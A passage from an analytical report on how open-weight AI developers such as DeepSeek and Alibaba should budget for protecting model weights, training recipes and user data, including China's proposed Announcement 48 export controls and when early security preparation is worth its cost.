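| Limits on outbound data | Very large files, including weights | Weaker, though it also protects the training data |
| Few stored copies of the weights | Weights | Weaker against theft, but fewer copies are easier to check for tampering |
| Hardened serving interfaces | Weights of models in use | None for published models; unchanged for hosted-only ones |
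| Identity checks, such as multifactor login | Everything behind a login | Almost unchanged |
| Device security | Anything staff can reach from their computers | Almost unchanged |
| Insider monitoring | Files, code and accounts that staff can misuse | Almost unchanged |

Limits on outbound data make weights slow to steal because weights are so large. At one byte per parameter, Qwen3.8-Max would fill 2.4 terabytes. If a company let only 10 gigabytes a day leave its training network, a thief would need 240 days to copy the model over that connection. A one-megabyte file of training notes would take about nine seconds. The text Alibaba used to train Qwen3 would take about 39 years, assuming roughly four bytes for each of its 36 trillion tokens. So a developer with a valuable dataset might keep the limit even if it no longer needed to protect its weights.

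A serving interface is the software through which users or other programs send requests to a model. Hardening it means ensuring it returns answers but never the weights. *CloakLM* (2026) explains why models in use are especially exposed. Companies often train on tightly controlled, purpose-built clusters, but they may serve the finished model from rented chips in many shared data centres, where the same weights can stay for millions of requests. The paper proposes disguising how a chip's memory is arranged to make the model harder for an intruder to extract. DeepSeek would gain nothing from this while serving a model anyone can download, but Alibaba could have good reason to use it for Qwen4-Max.

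Other defences stop outsiders from reconstructing a model by sending it many carefully chosen requests. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists such reconstruction among the ways to copy a model without breaking in. A company can, for example, withhold the probabilities that the model gives to possible next words. This is pointless for a published model, since users can calculate those probabilities themselves.

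Gekker and colleagues recommend work on hardware that would protect weights even from top-tier attackers, partly so that governments could use AI in highly sensitive settings. Such hardware would be hard to justify for a model due for release in a few days, but it might still make sense for a developer that expects to keep some models secret for years.

Identity checks, device security and insider monitoring are harder to cut because staff use the same accounts and computers for many jobs. A thief who steals an engineer's login may get a checkpoint, the code that trained it and notes on failed experiments. Another employee's login may give access to users' conversations or the page where the company publishes its models. Publishing one checkpoint makes only that checkpoint less attractive to steal. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* notes that protecting weights requires secure buildings,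 hardware and software, as well as defences against insiders, so a closed developer would have to pay for most of these shared measures even if it cared only about weights.

A company can reduce the overlap by separating its systems, so that someone who breaks into one can't easily reach the others. *Investing in Cybersecurity* recommends dividing information this way and budgeting for each part according to its value and exposure. An open-weight developer could put release candidates on a moderately protected server and keep its recipes and user data behind stronger defences. The recipes and user data would still be at risk if the separation failed, and a checkpoint can itself reveal part of the recipe.

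The model leaves out the burden that shared controls can place on researchers. According to ChinaTalk's account of the leaked minutes, DeepSeek's researchers choose what to work on for about half their time. Strict access rules and close monitoring could make it harder for them to follow up an idea outside their usual work. If Liang is right that the team is DeepSeek's main asset, security that drives researchers away could do more harm than the theft it prevents. That is a good argument for limiting strict controls to the most sensitive material, but multifactor login and prompt software updates would hardly interfere with research.

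### Unknown probabilities

Gordon and Loeb admit that companies have no simple way to find the probability of an attack or of its success. In the example with recipes and data, the open developer should spend $9.6 million if α, which measures how well each extra million works, is 1. The best amount rises to $23.5 million if α is 0.1 and falls to $3.3 million if α is 10. An error of this size in α changes the best amount more than the decision to publish does.

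The percentage cut is less sensitive to α. Across that whole range, moving from closed to open weights reduces the best amount to spend by 39 to 47 percent. The choice of formula matters more, since the second formula gives a cut of 18 percent. Willemson points out that nobody has reason to think either formula describes a real case. A security manager could therefore use the model to check whether a proposed cut is far too large, but not to set a budget to the nearest million.

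More risk does not always justify more spending. The second formula justifies spending $4.1 million to protect a secret with L = 50 and a 50 percent chance of leaking, but nothing to protect one with a 99 percent chance. Gordon and Loeb give the example of a company's plan to sell one of its businesses. So many people may know about the plan that even mild protection would cost too much. The same is probably true of a training trick that fits in a sentence and that half the industry's engineers have heard of. Publishing such a trick, as DeepSeek often does, may be more sensible than guarding it.

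Large fixed costs can also turn a gradual cut in spending into an all-or-nothing decision. In the weights-only example, the best level of extra spending saves the open developer about $6.4 million and the closed developer about $173 million, net of its cost. If an isolated network for weights cost $10 million before it gave any protection, the closed developer should still build it, but the open developer should not and might then spend nothing extra on protecting weights.

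### Attackers who adapt

The model fixes the probability of an attack in advance, but real attackers respond to what a developer does. If they know that it publishes its models, they may stop trying to steal weights and go after its recipes or the release page. They may also learn when the next model is due and attack shortly before, in which case the developer would be wrong to assume that the risk is the same every week.

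*A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (Callegaro, Fontana and colleagues, 2025) addresses part of this problem. Attacks often come in bursts, for example after someone discovers a new software flaw. In the paper's model, each attack makes another more likely for a while, and security measures lose value as technology changes. In simulations, a company that adjusted its spending as attacks arrived did significantly better than one that fixed its spending at the start.

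The same reasoning suggests that an open-weight developer could adjust some of its protection around release dates, although the simulated attackers don't watch those dates or look for the least protected asset. The developer could limit access and monitor outgoing traffic more closely once a model starts working well, then relax the measures specific to that model on the day of release. This would be cheaper than permanent protection, as long as the company could tighten security fast enough and didn't decide at the last moment to keep the weights private.

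### State attackers

A company's calculation is least reliable when the attacker is a government. Gordon and Loeb's model excludes catastrophic losses and the protection of national assets. A foreign intelligence service may not care whether a theft is profitable, and the most capable attackers on RAND's scale can spend up to $1 billion on a single operation. Against such an attacker, the open developer's $9.6 million might make little difference.

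A company that can't afford to stop a state from stealing its weights may sensibly concentrate on stopping everyone else. Bengio and colleagues note that private companies may lack the resources to protect themselves adequately, and have no access to governments' secret intelligence about threats. These limits give governments a reason to help, but don't show that the loss would be small. The country could also lose more than the company. For example, a theft of DeepSeek's training methods might matter to Beijing because it helped an American laboratory, even if DeepSeek's sales didn't suffer.

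When a developer plans to publish a model's weights, a foreign state will soon have them anyway, so the developer has more reason to guard its training recipe, its chip records and the integrity of the release than the weights themselves. Shared controls protect all three better than limits on copying weights.

### Harm that the company doesn't pay for

A security budget that makes sense for a company can still be too small to protect everyone else. *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* (2018), a report by the US president's Council of Economic Advisers, warns that private companies may rationally underinvest in security because attacks also harm people outside the company. A company that counts only its own losses will therefore underestimate the benefit of preventing an attack.

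*Investing in Cybersecurity* describes an extension of the Gordon–Loeb model that adds these outside losses to the company's own. Suppose an intrusion at the open developer would cost the developer 225 and other people 375, for a total of 600. Under the first formula, the best amount for society is then $16.3 million, the same amount the closed developer in the earlier example should have spent based on its own losses alone. Counting only its own losses, the open developer would spend $9.6 million, which would leave the attacker with a 4.7 percent chance of success instead of 2.9 percent.

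For an open-weight developer, most of this harm to outsiders would probably come from tampering before release or the theft of users' conversations, and little from stolen weights. The developer would lose some business and reputation after tampering or a theft of conversations, but outsiders would normally bear some of the harm.

Customers could reward companies that protect them well, but they can't see how much a company spends on security. *Cyber Risk and Security Investment*, a model published by the Bank of Canada, finds that companies therefore underinvest, even when they try to signal their efforts to customers. A regulator can correct this by setting a minimum security standard or making companies bear more of their customers' losses.

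People who download a model for free would find it difficult to hold its developer liable for damage. The MIT licence that DeepSeek uses provides the model "as is" and disclaims such liability. The person who downloads it may also live in another country and have no other dealings with DeepSeek. Courts don't always uphold these disclaimers, but DeepSeek has little reason to budget for claims it doesn't expect to pay.

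## What happens if a developer or Beijing stops the releases?

An open-weight developer can justify spending less on guarding weights only if it keeps publishing them. If it holds a model back, it has to protect the weights for as long as the model is useful, instead of the few days it had expected, and it starts with whatever security it has at the time. A developer might hold a model back to make money, because the government restricts exports, or because tests suggest the model is too dangerous to publish.

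### Who would want the file

A developer that closes a model for commercial reasons, as Alibaba has done with most of its Max models, mainly needs to protect it from people who would otherwise have downloaded it for free, including competitors who would study and build on it and hosting companies that would sell access to it. The developer also has to watch its API for distillation, which matters much less when anyone can download the model. But it can prepare, because it chooses when to close the model.

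A government ban on publishing would give foreign laboratories and intelligence agencies a reason to steal weights they could otherwise have downloaded. The company could also face legal trouble if careless staff or partners leaked the weights. Officials might still let Chinese customers have them, but then a single employee at any of those customers could post them abroad.

If the developer thinks a model is too dangerous to publish, the most likely thieves are criminals and hostile states seeking the ability that worried it. The developer needs to guard any version without safeguards and the test results that show how to bring out the dangerous behaviour. It may discover the danger only after chipmakers or hosting companies have copies, because testers need a nearly finished model.

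| Reason for closure | What newly needs protection | Likeliest attackers | Likely warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial decision | Flagship weights for their whole useful life; the API, against distillation | Competitors, insiders, unscrupulous hosting companies | As long as the company chooses |
| Government restriction | Weights, checkpoints and methods that may not go abroad; records that prove compliance | Foreign states and laboratories, staff and partners who leak | Months for a published draft, perhaps days for an informal order |
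| Model too dangerous | Versions without safeguards; test results and attack data | Criminals, hostile states | Little, if tests come at the end of training |

So far, Chinese developers worried about hacking seem to have preferred weakening their models' hacking abilities to withholding the weights. Ding and Anderson (2026), in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, report that recent models from Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot are worse at attacking computer systems and better at defending them. Before publishing the weights of GLM-5.3 in August, Z.ai reviewed the model's security and warned organisations about flaws in their systems. The developers had reason to be careful, since researchers at CrowdStrike said in October that hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries.

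How a developer weakens a model affects what it has to guard afterwards. A developer that filters attack material out of the training data, as Alibaba says it did for Qwen4-Max, may never create a more dangerous version, while one that trains the ability first and suppresses it later still has the earlier checkpoint on its servers. Xiaojian Li, who founded the safety company Fangcun AI, told Ding and Anderson that filtering balances cost and effect well but that no current method removes the risk completely.

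The reasons for a closure can also overlap. Alibaba had commercial and safety reasons to keep Qwen4-Max closed, and the model is also large enough for the draft export rule to cover it. Alibaba made it available to all developers on 16 November, the day after the public comment period on the draft ended, but the company had been keeping its Max models closed since long before the draft.

### The talks of July 2026

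Chinese officials have been discussing limits on foreign access to models since at least the summer of 2026, when they met with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. Reuters reported the talks in July. According to the version of the report in The Straits Times, the Ministry of Commerce led the meetings, and officials from the state planning agency attended. Two of the three unnamed sources said the limits might apply only to future models, and it was unclear whether they would ever take effect.

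Officials raised the idea of restricting who could fund AI startups, as well as the possible national security offence for leaks and theft. Both claims come from only one of the sources. The ministry, the planning agency and the companies did not respond to Reuters.

Two of the sources said that Anthropic's Mythos model had alarmed the authorities, who feared that it could exploit software flaws and that Washington might use it against China. The same fear could lead officials to keep a Chinese equivalent secret, to use it as a weapon and to stop others from using it against Chinese systems.

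Reuters couldn't learn how the limits would work, but it pointed to a discussion among Chinese legal experts in May. They proposed that developers of basic open-source tools would only have to file a notice, while more advanced technology would go through a security review. Developers would have to withhold the most sensitive models from the public or keep them within China. A journal of the Supreme People's Court published a summary of the discussion. The experts had no power to make rules, but the draft that followed in October also sorts technology into levels.

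### What Announcement 48 would control

China keeps a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. It added algorithms in 2020, after the first Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok unless the app's Chinese owner sold its American business. On 16 October 2026 the Ministry of Commerce and the Ministry of Science and Technology issued Announcement 48, which proposes 40 more entries, 23 of them in AI. The ministries would ban the export of 6 of these AI technologies and require licences for the other 17.

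One of the licensed entries covers the core technology of large models. The Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal (2026), in *技术出口目录修订*, lists its contents as weights, key checkpoints, underlying source code, architecture design, and methods for improving training and speeding up inference (running the finished model). These are most of the assets that an open-weight developer still has to itself after a release. The entry applies if the model meets any one of three conditions:

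- training took at least 10²⁶ operations;
- the model has at least 2 trillion parameters;
- its capability is at a "global leading" level, which means the world's top ten.

No released Chinese model had reached the first threshold by 20 October, according to ChinaTalk. According to Mint's *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max AI model* (2026), Qwen4-Max uses 71 billion parameters for each token. By the rule of six, Alibaba would have needed to train it on about 235 trillion tokens to reach 10²⁶, more than six times as many as it used for Qwen3.

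The parameter threshold is much easier to cross. ChinaTalk, citing Epoch AI, lists Kimi K3, Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 and Qwen3.8-Max among the models above it, and Qwen4-Max has since crossed it too. DeepSeek and Z.ai had no models that large, but ChinaTalk expects their next releases to exceed 2 trillion parameters. It also notes that developers choose the size of their models and could stay just below the threshold.

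A smaller model could still fall under the top-ten condition, which is broad. A note in the draft refers to rankings by "mainstream" Chinese and foreign testing organisations and large industrial platforms, without naming any. These rankings may cover overall performance, skill at particular kinds of work, volume of use, safety or training efficiency, among other things. A cheap and popular model might therefore qualify on use alone.

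A model's ranking at the time of export is the one that counts, according to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026). A developer that couldn't get a licence might therefore wait for its model to drop out of the top ten and then publish it. It would have to protect the weights until then, though they would be losing value.

Another entry covers methods for linking and scheduling more than 10,000 AI chips in one cluster. DeepSeek trained V3 on about a fifth of that number, so the entry would probably affect the largest cloud companies first. The draft also covers designs for AI chips made with 14-nanometre or newer technology, which matters to Alibaba because it designs its own.

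### Training data as a reason to control a model

Two more entries depend on a model's training data. Chinese law gives special protection to "important data", which could endanger national security, the economy or public safety if it leaked, and stricter protection to a narrower class called "core data". Under the draft, a company could not export a large model offered as a service if it had trained the model on core data, and would need a licence if it had used important data.

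A company could therefore break the rule by sending weights abroad even if the training data never left China. The ministries presumably reason that a model can reproduce some of its training data or pass on an ability it learned from that data.

The draft exempts a model from the important-data entry if anyone can lawfully obtain the data in public. It also exempts a model if important data made up no more than 0.1 percent of the total and three other conditions hold. The data must not have substantially improved the model's ability to develop core technology in the field concerned, the company must have taken "necessary security measures", and the model must not reproduce the data in its answers. If officials measured the share in tokens, 0.1 percent of Qwen3's training text would still be 36 billion tokens. To prove that it stayed below the limit, a company would need good records of where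 its data came from, which would also be worth stealing.

The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026), a Bloomberg report, describes the data and size conditions as if a model had to meet both to be covered. Jincheng Tongda & Neal treat them as separate entries and warn that a model exempt from one can still fall under the other. Akin's list of the entries supports Jincheng Tongda & Neal's reading. On that reading, a developer that had used no important data would still need a licence to export a 2.4-trillion-parameter model.

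### Selling access, sending files and publishing

The Ministry of Commerce answered questions about the draft on the day it came out. IT之家, a Chinese technology news site, reprinted the answers. The ministry said the test was whether restricted technology moved from China to another country. A foreign customer who sends a request to a server in China gets an answer but no weights, so the ministry would not restrict that service.

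| What the developer does with a restricted model | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Sells access through an API, app or website | Not an export of the model |
| Puts a lightweight version on users' devices | Not an export of the model |
| Runs the model on its own cloud abroad | Export, with an automatic licence available |
| Gives the weights to a foreign company to run | Export, normally needing a licence |
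| Publishes the weights for the first time | Export, with an automatic licence available |
| Passes on weights or methods that are already public | Outside the controls |

The rule would therefore let Alibaba sell access to Qwen4-Max from China. Under the July proposals, foreigners might have lost access to such a model altogether. But the ministry described the exemption for online services only for models in the licensed group, not for models trained on core data.

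As the last two rows of the table show, a model's first publication counts as an export, but the controls no longer apply once the model is public. The ministry says that companies will "basically" be able to export as soon as they report, so an automatic licence may be little more than a form. But officials would still have a formal opportunity to delay a release.

Publishing one set of a model's weights would not exempt everything related to the model from the proposed controls. For example, the controls would not cover the Qwen3.8-Max weights that Alibaba published, but they would still cover the model's unreleased checkpoints and the weights that let the hosted version read images.

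Research papers are a harder case. The ministry would exclude methods that researchers have already published, and it offers automatic licences for open-sourcing AI technology. But it didn't say clearly whether a company would need permission to describe a restricted training method in a paper for the first time. That could matter a good deal to DeepSeek, which has described many of its methods in papers.

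### The duty already in force

The new catalogue entries are still a proposal. The ministries took comments until 15 November 2026 and do not appear to have issued a final version. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), dated 3 December, still describes the changes as proposed.

Since 16 October, however, companies have had to register exports of the listed technologies with the Ministry of Commerce before they take place. The duty also covers exports that were under way on that date, and it lasts until the revised catalogue takes effect. A company must register if it transfers ownership of the technology abroad, licenses someone abroad to use it, or comes under foreign control. The ministry can add other cases. Registration is not a request for permission, and a company need not wait for the licensing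 rules before it applies.

ChinaTalk found no earlier revision of the catalogue that came with a temporary register. It thinks Beijing wants better information before it decides what to license. The ministry similarly says it wants to understand the demand for exports and guard against risks.

It is unclear whether a developer has to register before publishing weights. Jincheng Tongda & Neal give licensing model weights as an example of what companies must register, and an open licence does grant rights to people abroad. The registration form also asks about exports made without a contract, which ChinaTalk thinks may refer to open-sourcing. But the ministry leaves companies to judge whether the requirement applies to them, and Akin considers it unsettled which activities it covers.

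Early access for foreign partners is a clearer case. If Moonshot sent a foreign hosting company the unreleased weights of a model with more than 2 trillion parameters, it would be licensing a listed technology abroad and would apparently have to register first. Under the final rule, it might need an ordinary licence. These requirements could lead developers to send out fewer early copies, leaving thieves fewer places to steal them from.

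### Does the announcement require better security?

Announcement 48 controls transfers of the listed technology but does not appear to require companies to secure it, apart from the "necessary security measures" in the exemption for important data. No published account of the announcement mentions a minimum standard for storing weights, a limit on how many employees may use them or a duty to report a theft. A developer could apparently register every export correctly and still keep an unreleased flagship model on a poorly protected server.

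The rule could still make security more urgent. A company that needed a licence to send its weights to a partner in Singapore would find it awkward to explain how an intruder got them. The registration form has a field for the technology's secrecy grade, so some exporters may hold material that China's state secrets law already requires them to protect. An offence like the one officials discussed in July would go further, particularly if it punished accidental leaks as well as theft, but the October draft doesn't mention one.

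### Why Beijing may go on allowing releases

The ministry says it wants to support open-source AI, and the automatic licences are consistent with that. It also says that it consulted the main companies before publishing the draft and that most AI technology will remain free to export. It promises further help for exports among members of the World AI Cooperation Organization. It hopes to spread AI to developing countries through that organization, and free models are an inexpensive way to do so.

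China would give up a lot by stopping releases. According to ChinaTalk, openness has won Chinese developers trust, recognition and users around the world, though it has reduced their revenue. Webster points out that open releases also attract investors and staff, so Beijing has another reason not to stop them if it wants its startups to grow. If he is right that Alibaba closed its best Qwen3.6 model for business reasons, that decision is little evidence of what the government wants.

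These are good reasons to expect most releases to continue, but not as good for expecting all of them to. Charles Li, chief analyst at the security research group TeamT5, told Ding and Anderson that Beijing increasingly sees its models' hacking abilities as strategic assets. Officials could automatically approve dozens of ordinary models and stop one that was unusually good at finding software flaws. The draft already has separate entries for AI that finds such flaws, which companies would need a licence to export, and AI that writes and disguises malicious code to attack critical systems, which they could not export at all.

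The draft may even speed up releases for a while. ChinaTalk points out that companies have an incentive to publish large models before the rule becomes final, because public models fall outside the controls. A hurried developer would have less time to check whether anyone had tampered with the release candidate or whether the model was dangerous.

### How long it takes to become secure

A developer can decide in an afternoon to keep a model closed, but improving its security takes longer. The lead time is the delay between the decision and the better protection. The periods in the table are rough judgements, and a small company with one cluster could move faster than a large cloud provider.

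| Measure | Rough lead time | What takes the time |
|---|---|---|
| Remove unnecessary accounts, replace passwords and keys | Days to weeks | Finding every account and automated program that uses the weights |
| Monitor and limit outgoing data | Weeks to months | Learning what normal traffic looks like without halting research |
| Give staff access only through restricted software | Months | Rewriting tools that expect direct access to the files |
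| Separate the training and serving networks | Months to more than a year | Moving data and running jobs, buying equipment |
| Build an isolated site with specially protected hardware | Years | Design, construction, supply and testing |

A developer could probably complete many of the SL2 measures on RAND's scale within weeks, but SL5 would take years even for a well-funded company. A Chinese developer may wait even longer for hardware because of American export controls.

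New controls don't protect copies of the weights that have already left the developer. If DeepSeek had decided a week before V4's release to keep it closed, it would have had to find out what it had given Huawei and other chipmakers and ask for any weights back, and even then it could not have been certain that every copy was gone.

An intruder may also be inside the network already. Someone who stole an engineer's login months ago, when the only checkpoints on the server were days from publication, might have had little reason to take them, but could wait for the first model the company plans to keep private. Stricter rules for new logins won't remove a hidden program on a server, and a monitoring system trained while the intruder is active may treat the intruder's traffic as normal. The developer would have to search its machines, rebuild any that look suspect from clean copies and replace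 every key they held. This work is slow, and staff would be doing it just as the weights became more attractive to steal.

### When preparing early is worth the money

A calculation with invented numbers shows when a developer that still publishes its weights should pay to prepare for a closure. Suppose it could spend *c* = $4 million now to be ready to protect a closed flagship from the first day. Let *p* be the chance that a closure happens while the preparation is still useful. Without preparation, an attack's chance of success is higher by Δq while the developer is still building its defences. The potential loss from a theft is *L*, as in the earlier budget example.

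Preparing prevents an expected loss of *p* × Δq × *L*. It is worth the cost when

*p* > *c* / (Δq × *L*)

If Δq is 0.1 and *L* is $400 million, being unprepared for a closure costs the developer $40 million on average. If preparation costs $4 million, it is worthwhile when the chance of closure is above 10 percent. At 5 percent it would prevent $2 million of expected loss, and at 25 percent it would prevent $10 million.

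The threshold moves a long way when the assumptions change.

| Assumption | Preparation pays if *p* is above |
|---|---|
| Original figures | 10% |
| Loss of $100 million instead of $400 million | 40% |
| Extra chance of a successful theft of 0.02 instead of 0.1 | 50% |
| Preparation removes only 60% of the extra risk | 17% |
| $1.5 million of the cost is worth spending anyway, to protect recipes and user data | 6% |
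| Extra chance of 0.005 | Never |

The case for preparing also depends on how long the preparation stays useful. If it stays useful for three years and the chance of closure is 5 percent a year, the chance of at least one closure in that time is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14 percent. That is enough to justify the original $4 million, provided that sum includes three years of upkeep.

Alibaba easily passes this test because it closed its flagship again in November. It needs good protection for its weights now, whatever it does with the next model. For DeepSeek, an estimate well below 10 percent over several years would be hard to justify, even though its record of publishing every main model since V3 suggests a low figure. Its next large model may well fall under the draft, and nobody outside the government knows how often officials would hold up a licence.

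The calculation also treats the chances of closure and theft as unrelated. If Beijing stopped a release on security grounds, it would signal that the model was worth stealing, just when the developer was least ready to protect it. Δq would then be higher than for a routine commercial closure. For a dangerous model, *L* also leaves out most of the harm to other people.

### Could the developer just wait?

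A developer whose security isn't ready could delay launching a closed model. It could finish training, move the weights to encrypted offline storage, and open the API only after improving its security. If the delay did little harm, the developer would have little reason to pay for protection years in advance.

Waiting reduces sales, though, because competitors keep improving. Suppose again that a model is useful for 180 days and that the $400 million is spread evenly over them, or about $2.2 million a day. The developer can keep selling its previous model while it waits, so assume it loses only half this amount. A 36-day delay would then cost $40 million, the same as the expected loss from launching unprepared, and a longer delay would cost more than it saved.

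A short delay would make early preparation much less attractive. If preparation took only two weeks, waiting would cost about $16 million, and paying $4 million in advance would make sense only if the chance of closure were above roughly 26 percent. Waiting is therefore reasonable for measures such as replacing keys and cutting back access. It doesn't work for a separate network that takes nine months to build, because the model would be obsolete before the network was ready.

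Waiting also works better for some closures than others. A company that closes a model for commercial reasons can set the launch date to suit its security team. A government order might arrive after the model is running on the company's API, and the company would then have to withdraw it from paying customers to get the same protection. Waiting is easier to justify if the model is dangerous, because a theft could harm many other people. But the weights exist as soon as training ends, and offline storage can't protect copies that an intruder or a partner already has.

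The developer would also have to keep its other work going. It can't move checkpoints to offline storage while it still needs them for training, as DeepSeek needed V4's specialists. If it postponed one launch, it would still be training the next model on a network it hadn't yet secured.
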